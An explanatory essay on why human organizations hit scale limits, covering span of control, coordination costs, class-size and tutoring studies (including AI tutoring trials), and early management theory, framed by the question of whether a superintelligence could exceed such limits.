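# Scale Limits of Human Organizations, and Whether a Superintelligence Could Exceed Them

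## What does it mean for an organization to stop scaling?

An organization is a group of people who divide work among themselves. In a larger organization, members can specialize, share equipment and spread the cost of a good idea over more output. But someone also has to fit the pieces of work together, and the time and resources this takes are the *coordination cost*. Economists say an organization has *diseconomies of scale* when its size raises its cost per unit of output or lowers its output per person.

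Most people assume that these diseconomies eventually outweigh the gains from size. They expect a teacher with forty pupils to achieve less per pupil than a teacher with fifteen, and they expect much the same of managers and whole firms. But in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of the economic theory, Mookherjee (2009) points out that conventional models do not easily explain why large organizations are sluggish. In those models, a head office could collect everything its employees know and make every decision itself at least as well as any hierarchy could, so managers would have nothing to do.

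A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, might operate as a very large number of copies working together. Would such an organization face the same limits as human organizations, or could it grow far beyond them?

### Less per person, less in total, or not worth the money

People who say that an organization has stopped scaling may mean that output per person is falling, that total output is falling, or that further growth no longer pays. An invented example shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose an office processes insurance claims, and each employee's daily wage equals what the office earns on six claims.

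| Staff | Claims per day | Claims per person | Claims left after wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 180 | 9 | 60 |
| 40 | 280 | 7 | 40 |
| 80 | 260 | 3.25 | −220 |

Output per person falls from the first expansion. The owner should still go from 10 people to 20, because the ten recruits add 80 claims and cost the equivalent of 60. Going on to 40 is a mistake, because the next twenty recruits add 100 claims and cost the equivalent of 120. This is easy to miss because the average employee in the office of 40 still brings in more than the wage, but the decision depends on what the extra people add. Total output falls only when the office expands from 40 to 80.

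So falling output per person is the weakest of the claims, and it doesn't by itself limit an organization's size. Which of the other claims matters depends on the organization. A firm stops growing when growth no longer pays, while an army at war may keep recruiting as long as its total output still rises.

*The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) makes the best-known argument that adding people can reduce an organization's total output. It draws on the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, which had more than 1,000 people working on it at its peak. Twice as many people can pick a field of cotton in half the time, but programming is harder to divide because newcomers need training and the parts have to fit together. Brooks imagines three programmers on a four-month job who take two months to do the first month's work. Their manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends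 a month training them, so that month yields two person-months of work instead of five. The team must then redivide the job from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. Brooks estimates that the five finish no sooner than the original three would have.

This is the basis of Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which Brooks himself called an outrageous oversimplification. Much of the damage in the example comes from adding people suddenly and late. Training is needed only once, and a team that had started with five people would have done better. Only the communication among the parts is a problem of size itself.

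### Wider or deeper

Once one boss can no longer oversee everybody, an organization has two ways to grow. It can widen the *span of control*, the number of people who report directly to one manager, or add a *layer*, another level of managers.

If each manager supervises 10 people (a span of 10), 10,000 workers need 1,000 first-line managers, 100 managers above them, 10 above those, and one chief, for a total of 1,111 managers in four layers. With a span of 5, they need 2,000, 400, 80, 16, 4 and 1, or about 2,500 managers in six layers. In general, N workers with a span of s need about N/(s − 1) managers, and the number of layers is the logarithm of N to the base s, rounded up.

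Under this rule, a firm with 100,000 workers and a span of 10 needs 11,111 managers, which is still about one for every nine workers. Only the depth of the hierarchy has changed, from four layers to five. Because growth at a constant span barely changes the proportion of managers, any harm from size must come from something else.

The argument against ever wider spans is that attention is finite. In one model that Mookherjee describes, an owner has a fixed amount of time to check on workers. With more workers, the owner is less likely to catch any one of them slacking, so each does less for the same wage. Profit therefore peaks at some finite number of workers. Adding layers of management avoids this limit but introduces *control loss*, the share of a superior's intentions that is lost on the way down. If every layer loses a fixed share, however small, profit again peaks at a finite size.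 If the losses shrink towards zero, the most profitable size grows without limit.

Layers can also save money. *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) uses a theory in which employees solve common problems themselves and pass rare ones up. Adding an expert at the top costs one large salary, but everyone below can then know less and be paid less. This saves money only if the firm has enough output to spread the salary over, and in this theory the lowest achievable average cost keeps falling as layers are added. The behavior of French manufacturers between 2002 and 2007 fit the theory. Firms that grew a little enlarged their existing layers and paid higher average wages in them, while firms that grew a lot tended to add a layer, and average wages in their old layers fell. The study was not designed to show how a new layer affects a firm's performance,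 but it makes it hard to see layers only as a source of loss.

The span is not fixed, either. The number of people reporting to a US chief executive doubled between 1986 and 2008, according to IZA World of Labor's *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?*, which offers no universal rule for the right number. Larger companies also seem to have wider spans. In data from Pave (2026), a vendor of pay-planning software, managers average 2.51 direct reports in companies of up to 25 people and 5.80 in those above 1,000.

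### Counting the links

Hierarchies exist because the number of possible links between people grows faster than the number of people. In a group of n people, each can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links. Ten people have 45 links, and a hundred people have 4,950, which is 110 times as many. If each link took 15 minutes a week, each member of a group of ten would spend 2.25 hours a week on them. In a group of 161, they would fill each member's forty-hour week and leave no time for other work.

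Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024), in *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, model this with a firm that has no departments. In their example, one in five pairs of workers clashes, a manager can settle ten clashes, and a manager costs half of what a worker produces. A hundred workers then have 990 clashes and need 99 managers. At about 200 workers, the firm needs about 400 managers, and their pay equals the firm's entire output. The surplus after paying managers peaks at around 100 workers, while the surplus *per worker* falls from the start. The firm can avoid this limit by splitting into divisions whose members rarely deal with outsiders. The number of managers then needs to grow only in proportion to the number of workers.

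A reporting tree takes this idea to its limit. Everyone except the person at the top has exactly one link upwards, so n people need n − 1 links, which is 9 for ten people and 99 for a hundred. The firm with 10,000 workers and 1,111 managers needs 11,110 links, compared with about 62 million if everyone were linked to everyone else.

A tree has few links, but it puts people far apart. Two workers in different main branches of that firm are eight steps apart, and a message that follows the official route passes through seven managers. With a span of 5 and six layers, it passes through eleven. Brooks argues that the purpose of organization is to reduce the amount of communication that the work requires, but that the tree is a structure of authority and only a "barely passable approximation" of who needs to talk to whom. Real organizations fill the gaps with task forces and committees. The number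 of links that people actually use must therefore lie somewhere between n − 1 and n(n − 1)/2, and much of the disagreement about scale is about where in that range it falls.

### Exponents and effect sizes

A *scaling exponent* describes how fast something grows with size. It is the β in Y ∝ N^β, where N is size and Y is the quantity measured. Doubling N multiplies Y by 2^β. Y grows in proportion to N when β is 1, faster when β is above 1, and more slowly when β is below 1. The number of links in a reporting tree has an exponent of about 1. If everyone is linked to everyone else, the exponent is about 2, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the links. Yang and colleagues cite phone records in which human contacts grow with an exponent of 1.2, much closer to the exponent for a tree.

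Cities provide a standard example for output. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, found that the economic output of US metropolitan areas grows with population to the power 1.126. Since 2^1.126 is about 2.18, a city twice as large produces 118% more in total and 9% more per head. (Their often-repeated figure of 15% more per head with every doubling is loose. Even their typical exponent of 1.15 gives only 11%.)

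When an organization's output is modeled as a power of its headcount, an exponent between 0 and 1 means that output per person falls as the organization grows, while total output keeps rising without limit. Showing that total output peaks, or that growth stops being worthwhile, requires other evidence.

Exponents also depend heavily on what counts as size, and different choices can make big firms look efficient or inefficient. *Asymmetric Influence of Employees and Trading Partners on Company's Sales* (Kobayashi, Takayasu and colleagues, 2018) covers more than two million Japanese firms, whose sales grow roughly as the number of employees to the power 1.2. A firm with twice the staff therefore sells about 15% more per employee. But larger firms also have more trading partners. With the number of partners held fixed, the exponent on employees in 2014 was 0.72, and doubling the staff went with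 18% lower sales per employee. In *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021), which covers 31,553 listed US companies, size means assets, and sales grow more slowly than assets.

For experiments on classes or teams, researchers more often report an *effect size* in standard deviations (SD), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Suppose scores on a test typically lie about 100 points from the average, and pupils in small classes average 520 against 500 in large ones. The effect size is 20/100, or 0.2 SD. A difference of 3 points on a test with a spread of 15 points would be the same effect size. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it.

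### Why raw comparisons mislead

Comparing large groups with small ones can mislead us about whether size does harm, because of the *selection problem*. Somebody decided who went into which group, usually for a reason, so the groups differ before size has had any effect.

West and Woessmann (2003), in *Which School Systems Sort Weaker Students into Smaller Classes?*, illustrate how sorting pupils can bias estimates of class-size effects. They imagine a school system in which class size has no effect on learning, and half the pupils are disruptive and score 100 points lower than the rest. If administrators put all the disruptive pupils into classes of 10 and everyone else into classes of 20, the small classes score 100 points lower, and a naive analyst would conclude that each additional classmate raises a pupil's score by 10 points. If administrators put only 60% of the disruptive pupils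 and 40% of the others into small classes, there is still a spurious gap of 20 points.

Real administrators do something similar. In most of the 18 school systems that West and Woessmann examined, schools with weaker pupils had smaller classes, which makes large classes look better than they are. The United States was the exception, with weaker pupils more often in schools with larger classes, so a raw American comparison exaggerates the harm of large classes.

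Differences in managers' ability can hide the drawbacks of a wide span of control. A good manager's decisions matter more when they affect more people, so a sensible firm gives its best managers the most subordinates. *Performance, Career Dynamics, and Span of Control* (Smeets, Waldman and Warzynski, 2013) used records from a large European high-tech manufacturer, including who reported to whom, and found that managers with better performance ratings tended to gain subordinates. The study covers only one firm, but the practice is not unusual. Where firms follow it, large teams may do as well as small ones only because better managers run them.

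The same goes for whole companies. Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, explained firm sizes by the distribution of managerial talent in the population. In Rosen's (1982) model, from *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, firm size rises more than proportionately with the manager's talent. If that is right, a large firm's high productivity partly reflects the people who made it large, and does not show what would happen if a small firm hired another thousand employees. Most of these biases make large units look better than they are. A finding that large units do as well as small ones is therefore weak evidence that size is harmless, unless people were assigned to units at random, which is much easier to arrange for school classes than for companies.

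## Do students learn less in larger classes?

The evidence that students learn less in larger classes is weaker than most parents and teachers expect. One large experiment found clear gains from small classes, but most other studies found little or no gain.

### The Tennessee experiment

Project STAR (Student/Teacher Achievement Ratio) ran in 79 Tennessee schools from 1985 to 1989. Each school randomly assigned its pupils (11,571 in all) and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or regular classes of 22 to 25. Pupils were supposed to stay in the same type of class from kindergarten through third grade, after which everyone returned to regular classes.

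Pupils in small classes scored about 0.2 SD higher during the experiment, according to Dynarski, Hyman and Schanzenbach (2013), *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Childhood Investments on Postsecondary Attainment*. IZA World of Labor's *Class size* puts the gain at 0.048 SD for each pupil fewer, which would make the total gain nearly twice as large. The test-score advantage faded after the experiment ended and was no longer statistically significant by eighth grade, according to Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2010), *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*

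Some benefits appeared much later. By age 30, 38.5% of pupils from regular classes had attended college, and Dynarski and colleagues found that being in a small class raised that chance by 2.7 percentage points. The gain was 5.8 points for black pupils and 7.3 points in the poorest third of schools. Small classes also seemed to raise degree completion by 1.6 points, but that difference could be due to chance. Chetty and colleagues matched the pupils to their tax records and found no significant difference in earnings at age 27, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile gain.

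A third group in STAR had regular-sized classes with a full-time teacher's aide. These pupils did no better than those in regular classes without a full-time aide. The other regular classes already had an aide for a third of the time, so the two groups differed less than it sounds. Still, the result suggests that the number of pupils per adult is the wrong measure. Learning may depend instead on how many children share the room, or on what the second adult is able to do.

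*Economic Considerations and Class Size* (Krueger 2003) estimates a return of about 6% on cutting classes from 22 pupils to 15. IZA World of Labor concludes that the benefits of the Tennessee program were roughly equal to its costs. So even in the most favorable large study, a school that let its classes grow from 15 pupils to 22 would save about as much money as the lost learning was worth.

### Israel's cap of forty

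Most schools will not assign pupils at random, so researchers look for rules that do something similar by accident. Israel has one. Its public schools may not put more than 40 pupils in a class, a limit known as Maimonides' rule after the twelfth-century scholar who proposed it. If a grade has r pupils and the school follows the rule exactly, the average class has

r / (⌊(r − 1)/40⌋ + 1)

pupils, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A grade of 40 forms one class of 40, and a grade of 41 forms two classes that average 20.5. At 80 pupils the average class is back up to 40, and at 81 it drops to 27. A neighborhood with 41 ten-year-olds is presumably much like a neighborhood with 40, so if its pupils do better, the smaller classes are the likely reason.

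In *Using Maimonides' Rule to Estimate the Effect of Class Size* (1997), Angrist and Lavy applied this idea to Israeli test results from the early 1990s. Among fifth graders tested in 1991, each additional pupil in a class lowered scores by roughly a quarter of a point on a scale of 0 to 100. Ten additional pupils would therefore lower scores by two or three points, while class averages that year typically differed by 8 to 10 points. Disadvantaged pupils seemed to gain most from small classes. Third graders tested in 1992 showed little sign of any effect, which Angrist and Lavy thought might reflect problems with that year's tests.

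Two decades later, the same two economists repeated the study with two new co-authors and a much larger sample. *Maimonides' Rule Redux* (Angrist, Lavy and colleagues, 2019) examined 240,310 fifth graders in 8,823 classes, tested between 2002 and 2011, and no longer found the effect. The estimated change in scores per additional pupil was between −0.03 and 0.03 points, and the margin of error was small enough that removing ten pupils from a class would be unlikely to raise scores by more than about one point.

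The new data also showed some cheating. Far too many schools reported enrollments just above 40 or 80, and too few reported enrollments just below. Israel's education ministry pays schools by the number of classes, so a headmaster with 40 pupils in a grade has a strong reason to add one more. The ministry had warned schools against moving children between grades or enrolling children who lived abroad. If savvier headmasters also ran schools with richer pupils, the cheating could bias the results. Angrist and colleagues avoided this by using birthdays to calculate how many pupils should have been in each grade. With those numbers, the spikes disappeared and the effect of class size was still about zero.

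There are three possible explanations for why the effect disappeared, but none fits well. The median class had shrunk from 31 pupils to 28, some schools had hired extra staff with parents' money, and teachers may have become better at preparing pupils for the tests. But the effect did not differ between rich and poor schools, and it did not decline from 2002 to 2011, as it should have if test preparation was gradually wiping it out. Angrist and colleagues now consider their own 1991 result unusual, and think the forgotten finding of no effect among third graders in 1992 is more typical of Israel. Their change of mind is especially credible because two of them had made their names partly with the original finding.

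### What all the studies show together

A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many studies. *Publication Bias and Model Uncertainty in Measuring the Effect of Class Size* (Opatrny, Havranek and colleagues, 2023, now in the Journal of Labor Economics) is the largest on this subject. It covers 1,767 estimates from 62 studies and 42 features of the data and methods behind each estimate.

The table shows how much test scores rise, in standard deviations (SD), when a class has ten fewer pupils. The middle column is the plain average of the published estimates. The last column estimates what an ideal study of each kind would have found, after adjusting for differences in method and for publication bias (journals' tendency to print striking results).

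| Type of study | Average gain from ten fewer pupils | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| STAR experiment | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Caps on class size, as in Israel | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Other chance variation in class size | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Comparisons within the same pupils or classes | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| All studies | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Opatrny and colleagues conclude that class size has no effect outside STAR, including for disadvantaged pupils. They found little publication bias overall, except in the five most prestigious economics journals, where statistically significant results were more than four times as likely to appear as insignificant ones. One of those journals published both the main STAR paper and the original Israeli study.

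An earlier and much stricter review reached a similar conclusion. THE Journal's *Meta-Analysis* (2018) reports that three Danish researchers started with 127 studies from 41 countries and kept only ten. Those ten suggested that smaller classes have at best a small benefit for reading and none for mathematics.

Not everyone accepts this reading of the literature. Education International's *The importance of class size* reports that a reviewer of more than 120 papers from 1979 to 2013 found only two prominent skeptics, the economists Eric Hanushek and Caroline Hoxby, who seemed to deny that small classes help. Education International is a federation of teachers' unions, which have an interest in more teachers, but that does not make the count wrong. However, a count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones, and the most precise estimates in the meta-analysis are very close to zero.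 The review also does not cover the later Israeli re-study.

Krueger had a sharper objection to an older survey by Hanushek, which gave equal weight to each of 277 estimates from 59 studies. A few studies had supplied more than half of the estimates, and their estimates tended to be unfavorable. When *Economic Considerations and Class Size* weighted each study equally instead, more resources did go with better results. The objection partly applies to the newer meta-analysis too. When each study gets equal weight, the average gain from removing ten pupils rises from 0.04 to 0.07 SD, which is still a third of what STAR found.

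More seriously, the adjusted figures are very uncertain. The range around the overall result runs from a gain of 0.32 SD to a loss of 0.30 SD, and the STAR result falls well within it. The adjustment also involves judgment. For example, Opatrny and colleagues prefer recent studies, which find weaker effects, and this moves their estimate towards zero. Five of the ten methods they used to correct the raw average for publication bias still found a statistically significant gain, of between 0.005 and 0.08 SD for ten fewer pupils. A small benefit therefore fits their evidence at least as well as none. But the benefit would have to be much larger than that to justify the cost of the extra teachers. California needed about 50% more teachers when it cut its classes from 30 pupils to 20.

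This leaves STAR as the exception. Opatrny and colleagues suspect that its randomization failed. School principals controlled the assignments, and they find it hard to believe that no principal gave a small class to a favorite teacher or a pushy parent. Pupils also moved between class types in later years. But the evidence that randomization failed is weak. Dynarski and colleagues note that in the 18 schools with surviving records, 99.7% of pupils started in the type of class they were randomly assigned. The parents' tax returns show no difference in income or home ownership between the groups. The main analyses compare pupils by the type of class they first entered, so later moves cannot create a false advantage. A better reason for caution is that STAR was a single experiment in one state in the 1980s, and nobody has repeated it on that scale. Its teachers may also have tried harder in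 the hope of keeping their small classes.

Test scores may also miss some effects of class size. In Sweden, researchers who followed pupils into middle age found that smaller classes raised wages by enough to cover the cost, IZA World of Labor reports. But in the STAR experiment, the gain in test scores during the experiment accounted for all of the later gain in college attendance, which gives little support to the idea that studies finding no effect on scores missed later benefits.

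### If disruption is real, why are the effects so small?

The economist Edward Lazear proposed a simple model in *Educational Production* (2001) that makes some loss of teaching time in larger classes look almost unavoidable. A teacher can teach the class only while nobody is interrupting. Interruptions include bad behavior and questions to which everyone else knows the answer. If each pupil is quiet a share p of the time, independently of the others, then all n pupils are quiet at once a share pⁿ of the time.

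Suppose that p is 0.98, so each child interrupts 2% of the time. A class of 15 can then use 74% of its lesson, a class of 25 can use 60%, and a class of 40 can use 45%. Each pupil in the class of 40 learns much less than a pupil in the class of 15, but the teacher produces more learning in total because more pupils are learning during the usable time. Total learning is proportional to n·pⁿ, which keeps rising until the class has about 50 pupils.

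A school that knows this will put better-behaved pupils in larger classes. If an undisturbed lesson is worth V to each pupil and a teacher costs W, the best class size n maximizes V·pⁿ − W/n. If W is 3.4 times V, the best size is about 15 for pupils who are quiet 98% of the time (p = 0.98) and about 20 for those who are quiet 99% of the time. The larger class also gets more done, because 82% of its lesson is undisturbed, compared with 74% in the smaller class. Comparing the two would therefore wrongly suggest that larger classes help children learn, when the difference comes from the pupils' behaviour.

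If the school put 30 of the quieter pupils in a class, they too could use 74% of the lesson, and the comparison would show no effect of class size. But 30 of the less quiet pupils in one class could use only 55%. Because of the same selection problem, larger classes can reduce learning even when the measured effects are small.

The model accounts well for misleading comparisons between schools, and for why some orderly schools do well with large classes. It does much less to explain the Israeli estimates of zero effect, because there the 41st child splits the class whether the children are quiet or not. With p at 0.98, going from 40 pupils to 20 should raise usable time from 45% to 67%, and it is hard to see how that could leave test scores unchanged. With p at 0.998, usable time would rise only from 92% to 96%, and nobody would notice. So either most classes are far more orderly than the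 standard example suggests, or lost minutes affect test scores less than one would think.

Other explanations don't involve disruption. Teachers may teach a class of 20 the same way they taught a class of 30. Smaller classes also need more teachers, so some schools have to hire worse ones. California hired more than 25,000 additional teachers in two years, whereas the STAR schools needed few enough extra teachers that this was not much of a concern. Teacher quality can easily matter more than class size. STAR pupils who happened to get a kindergarten teacher with more than ten years of experience earned 6.9% more at age 27, although Chetty and colleagues caution that experience itself may not be the cause.

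Hanushek's *Evidence, Politics, and the Class Size Debate* makes the same point about a whole country. The number of pupils per teacher in the United States fell by a third between 1960 and 1995, but results did not visibly improve. Much else changed in American schools over those 35 years, so this is weak evidence by itself, but we would expect it if additional teachers bring little benefit to the pupils already there.

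### Broadcast and individual attention

Separating teaching into two activities explains much of the puzzle. An explanation at the blackboard is a broadcast. It takes the teacher ten minutes whether 15 pupils are listening or 30, and extra listeners take nothing away from the others as long as everyone can hear and stays quiet. Marking an essay, or finding out why one child keeps getting fractions wrong, is individual attention. The teacher has a fixed amount of it, so each pupil gets less in a larger class.

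Suppose a teacher spends 40 minutes of an hour's lesson broadcasting to the whole class and 20 on individual help. In a class of 30, each pupil gets 40 seconds of help. Halving the class doubles this to 80 seconds but requires a second teacher. Large effects of class size would therefore be surprising, since almost all the teaching each pupil receives is broadcast in either case. The same arithmetic may explain why nothing improved in Kenya when classes shrank from 82 pupils to 44, which would raise each child's share from 15 seconds to 27. IZA World of Labor offers a simpler explanation, which is that the teacher was often absent. A manager's time divides among subordinates in much the same way.

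Online courses are an especially good place to study the effect of class size, because a recorded lecture can reach any number of students and they can't disturb one another. *The effects of class size in online college courses* (2017), by Bettinger, Doss and colleagues, describes an experiment covering more than 100,000 enrollments in nearly 4,000 classes at DeVry University, a large for-profit institution in the United States. The regular classes had 31 students on average, and the others were about 10% larger. The extra students made no detectable difference to grades or to whether students stayed in college.

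The change was very small, about three students per class. The professors still had to grade work and answer questions, but three more students probably did not strain them much. The experiment supports the view that adding a few students to a broadcast is harmless, but it did not test whether one professor could answer questions from 300 students.

### One-to-one tutoring

Tutoring works much better than a modest cut in class size, as it should if individual attention matters. The most famous claim for it is in *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), where the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor did better than 98% of pupils in an ordinary class of about 30. That is a difference of two SD, or ten times the gain from small classes in STAR. Since no country could afford a tutor for every child, Bloom asked whether some method of teaching groups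 could achieve the same.

Bloom's two-SD figure is almost certainly too high as a guide to what tutoring normally does. It came from experiments by two of his doctoral students, in which children spent about three weeks on a narrow topic, such as probability or map-making, and then took a test on exactly that topic. The tutored children also had to keep correcting their work until they reached a high score, a method known as mastery learning. Ordinary-sized classes that used mastery learning without tutors gained about one SD, so by Bloom's numbers, half of the effect did not need individual attention.

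Later trials found smaller effects. *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2011) estimated the average effect of human tutors at 0.79 SD. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) pooled 96 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.37 SD. That is still large by the standards of education research, and several times the effect that class-size studies suggest for removing ten pupils from a class.

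But tutoring gets less effective as programs grow. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) collected 265 randomized trials. In the trials that most resembled a large American program with standardized tests, the effects were a third to a half as large as in the full set. After the pandemic, the school district of Nashville, Tennessee, built a tutoring program for thousands of pupils. Kraft, Edwards and Cannata (2024) found that it produced gains of 0.04 to 0.09 SD in reading and none in mathematics.

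Tutoring programs probably get weaker results as they grow because of the organization around the tutors. Individual attention scales in proportion to the number of tutors, since each tutor still works with one pupil at a time. But a small program can pick excellent tutors and watch them closely, while a large one has to take whoever is available, fit sessions into thousands of timetables and follow up with children who don't turn up. Some of the measured decline may not be real, because small trials more often use tests that closely match the tutoring. Any real decline is a diseconomy of scale in hiring and administration.

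### Can individual attention be copied?

AI tutors make it possible to test why large tutoring programs do worse. A program can give each pupil a separate copy of the same tutor, and adding copies doesn't lower their quality. AI should fix the problem if the cause is a shortage of good tutors, but it won't if the cause is that pupils don't show up or don't try.

The most impressive result so far comes from a Harvard physics course. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 students study one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in class. The class was a good one, with group exercises instead of a plain lecture. Students still learned 0.73 to 1.3 SD more from the AI, typically in less time. That is between a third and two thirds of the effect Bloom claimed, and the evidence has some of the same weaknesses. The trial covered only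 two lessons, tested students on just that material, and used students who are unusually good at studying. The instructors had also written the correct solutions into the tutor's instructions, so the tutor was partly broadcasting their work.

Students can also use individual help to avoid learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a trial in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with or without GPT-4. An ordinary chatbot raised their practice scores by 48%, and a version that gave hints but withheld the answers raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practiced with only their books and notes, apparently because they had let it do the work. The version with hints avoided this harm, but its users did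 no better than students who had practiced without AI.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school program in Nigeria in which secondary-school pupils practiced English with a GPT-4 chatbot while teachers guided the sessions. The pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The control group had no extra lessons, so the gain includes the effect of additional hours with a teacher. It also includes what the pupils learned about AI by using it, which most people wouldn't count as better schooling.

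All three trials used models that are now well out of date, and a newer AI tutor may be better at detecting when a pupil has stopped thinking. The trials were also too small to show whether the gains would hold in larger programs. The human tutoring programs that had disappointing results served thousands of pupils, far more than any of these AI trials.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a small British trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, comes closest to comparing AI directly with human tutors. The 165 pupils, from five secondary schools, got help by text message when they made a mistake in mathematics. Some chatted with a human tutor, while others got messages drafted by an AI and checked by a human tutor. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts with few or no changes. On the first questions of the next topic, the pupils with AI help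 answered 66% correctly, against 61% for those with a human tutor alone. A tutor still had to read every AI draft before it was sent, so this arrangement saves only part of the tutor's time.

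## How many people can one manager supervise?

A manager's time is limited, so with enough subordinates, some will get too little help or too little checking. Writers on management have been looking for the limit for about a century. They have not found a number that holds for every kind of work, but they have learned a fair amount about what the limit depends on.

### From three to six

The British general Sir Ian Hamilton proposed an influential limit in 1921. He thought the average brain works best when it handles "from three to six other brains". A boss with two branch heads would not have enough to do, one with three would be fairly busy, and one with six would have a ten-hour day. Hamilton also described a politician who took charge of munitions, gave 17 subordinates direct access, and nearly died of overwork. At about the same time, the president of General Electric said at a dinner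 that the eight or nine people reporting to him were too many and that he was cutting the number to four or five.

These were rules of thumb from experience. In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to give them a mathematical basis, and *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted his attempt. Lyndall Urwick, a British writer on management, later taught that nobody can supervise more than five or six people whose work interlocks.

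Graicunas started from the finding that most people can repeat no more than about six digits after hearing them once. He took this as a sign that the brain can attend to only about six things at a time. (Supervising people is not much like remembering digits, since a manager does not have to think about everybody at once.) He then argued that managers underestimate their burden because they count only their subordinates and not the relationships involved. In his example, Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. Dick behaves differently when Harry is in the room, and Harry when Dick is, which makes two more. Dick also has an opinion of Harry, and Harry of Dick, and Tom has to keep both in mind when the two work together, which brings the total to six.

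For n subordinates, the count has three parts:

- There are n direct relationships, one with each subordinate.
- There are n(n − 1) cross relationships, because each subordinate has an opinion of n − 1 colleagues.
- There are n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships. Tom may meet each subordinate together with any selection of the other n − 1. There are 2^(n−1) such selections, including the empty one, which Graicunas leaves out because he has already counted meetings with one person.

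The sum is n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 5,110 | 5,210 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

Graicunas's total grows much faster than the number of pairs, roughly doubling with each new member in a large group. He concluded that no manager should have more than five subordinates, and that four was probably better. He also thought his formula explained "many notorious military disasters".

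The formula does not support that conclusion. Graicunas assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates, so he had assumed the answer from the start. The count is also somewhat arbitrary. Graicunas's second version counts each pair and each group only once, which gives 41 relationships instead of 100 for five subordinates, and 1,068 instead of 5,210 for ten.

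The bigger mistake is treating every possible relationship as work. If each one took a minute a week, a manager with ten subordinates would need 87 hours a week, and a manager with twelve would need 412, although a week has only 168. Many people manage teams of that size within normal working hours. Ten people can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, but nearly all of those groups never meet. A manager who calls the whole team together every Monday is dealing with just one of them.

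Graicunas partly saw this. He exempted routine work, and he noted that a British divisional commander in the First World War could manage six direct subordinates because three led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) makes a similar exception for the lowest level of supervision in business, where workers repeat the same operation, output figures show how each is doing, and senior workers lead unofficially. So even supporters of a narrow span meant it for people whose jobs depend on one another.

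### Simon's objection

Narrow spans also require more levels of management, a drawback their supporters tended to ignore. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Herbert Simon (1946), a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, compared the accepted principles of management to proverbs, which often come in contradictory pairs, like "Look before you leap" and "He who hesitates is lost". He pointed out that the principle of a narrow span conflicts with an equally plausible one, which is to minimize the number of levels a decision must pass through.

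Simon gave two competing proposals for a small health department. The first addresses a department where all eleven employees report to the health officer, who is overloaded with details such as clinic treatments. The remedy is to appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse and put a medical officer in charge of the clinics. In the second, the complaint is that the department already has an unnecessary level of supervision. The four best-trained of the twelve employees spend most of their time on administration, and decisions are delayed by repeated reviews. The remedy is to abolish the posts of chief inspector and head nurse and return both people to ordinary inspecting and nursing, with nine people reporting to the health officer.

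Both proposals sound sensible, and the principle of a narrow span cannot settle which is right. The second at least rests on a claim about workload that someone could check by following the health officer around for a week. The claim is that nine direct reports would add little to the officer's work because few matters besides schedules and general policy need coordinating.

The drawbacks of narrow spans are greatest in large organizations, where a decision that involves two branches may have to go up several layers to a common superior and back down. In the 10,000-worker firm described earlier, halving the span added two layers and more than doubled the number of managers.

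Simon complained that advocates of a narrow span had suggested "three, five, even eleven" without explaining how they chose. That is a little unfair to Graicunas, who had published a calculation, though it assumed its own answer and so hardly explained the choice. Simon did not offer a better number. If he was right, no general one exists, and each organization has to weigh the value of a manager's attention against its cost.

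### How many people managers supervise now

On average, American managers supervise twice as many people as Urwick's rule allows. In the Gallup surveys that Harter describes in *Span of Control*, the average manager had 10.9 direct reports in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2013, when Gallup first asked. But the median is five or six, so about half of managers are still within Urwick's limit.

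The average is much higher than the median because a few managers have very large teams. In Gallup's data, 37% of managers have fewer than five direct reports and 66% have fewer than ten, while 13% have 25 or more. If ten managers had 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12, 20 and 55 direct reports, the average would be 12, although seven of the ten would have fewer than ten. The median would be 5.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth managers.

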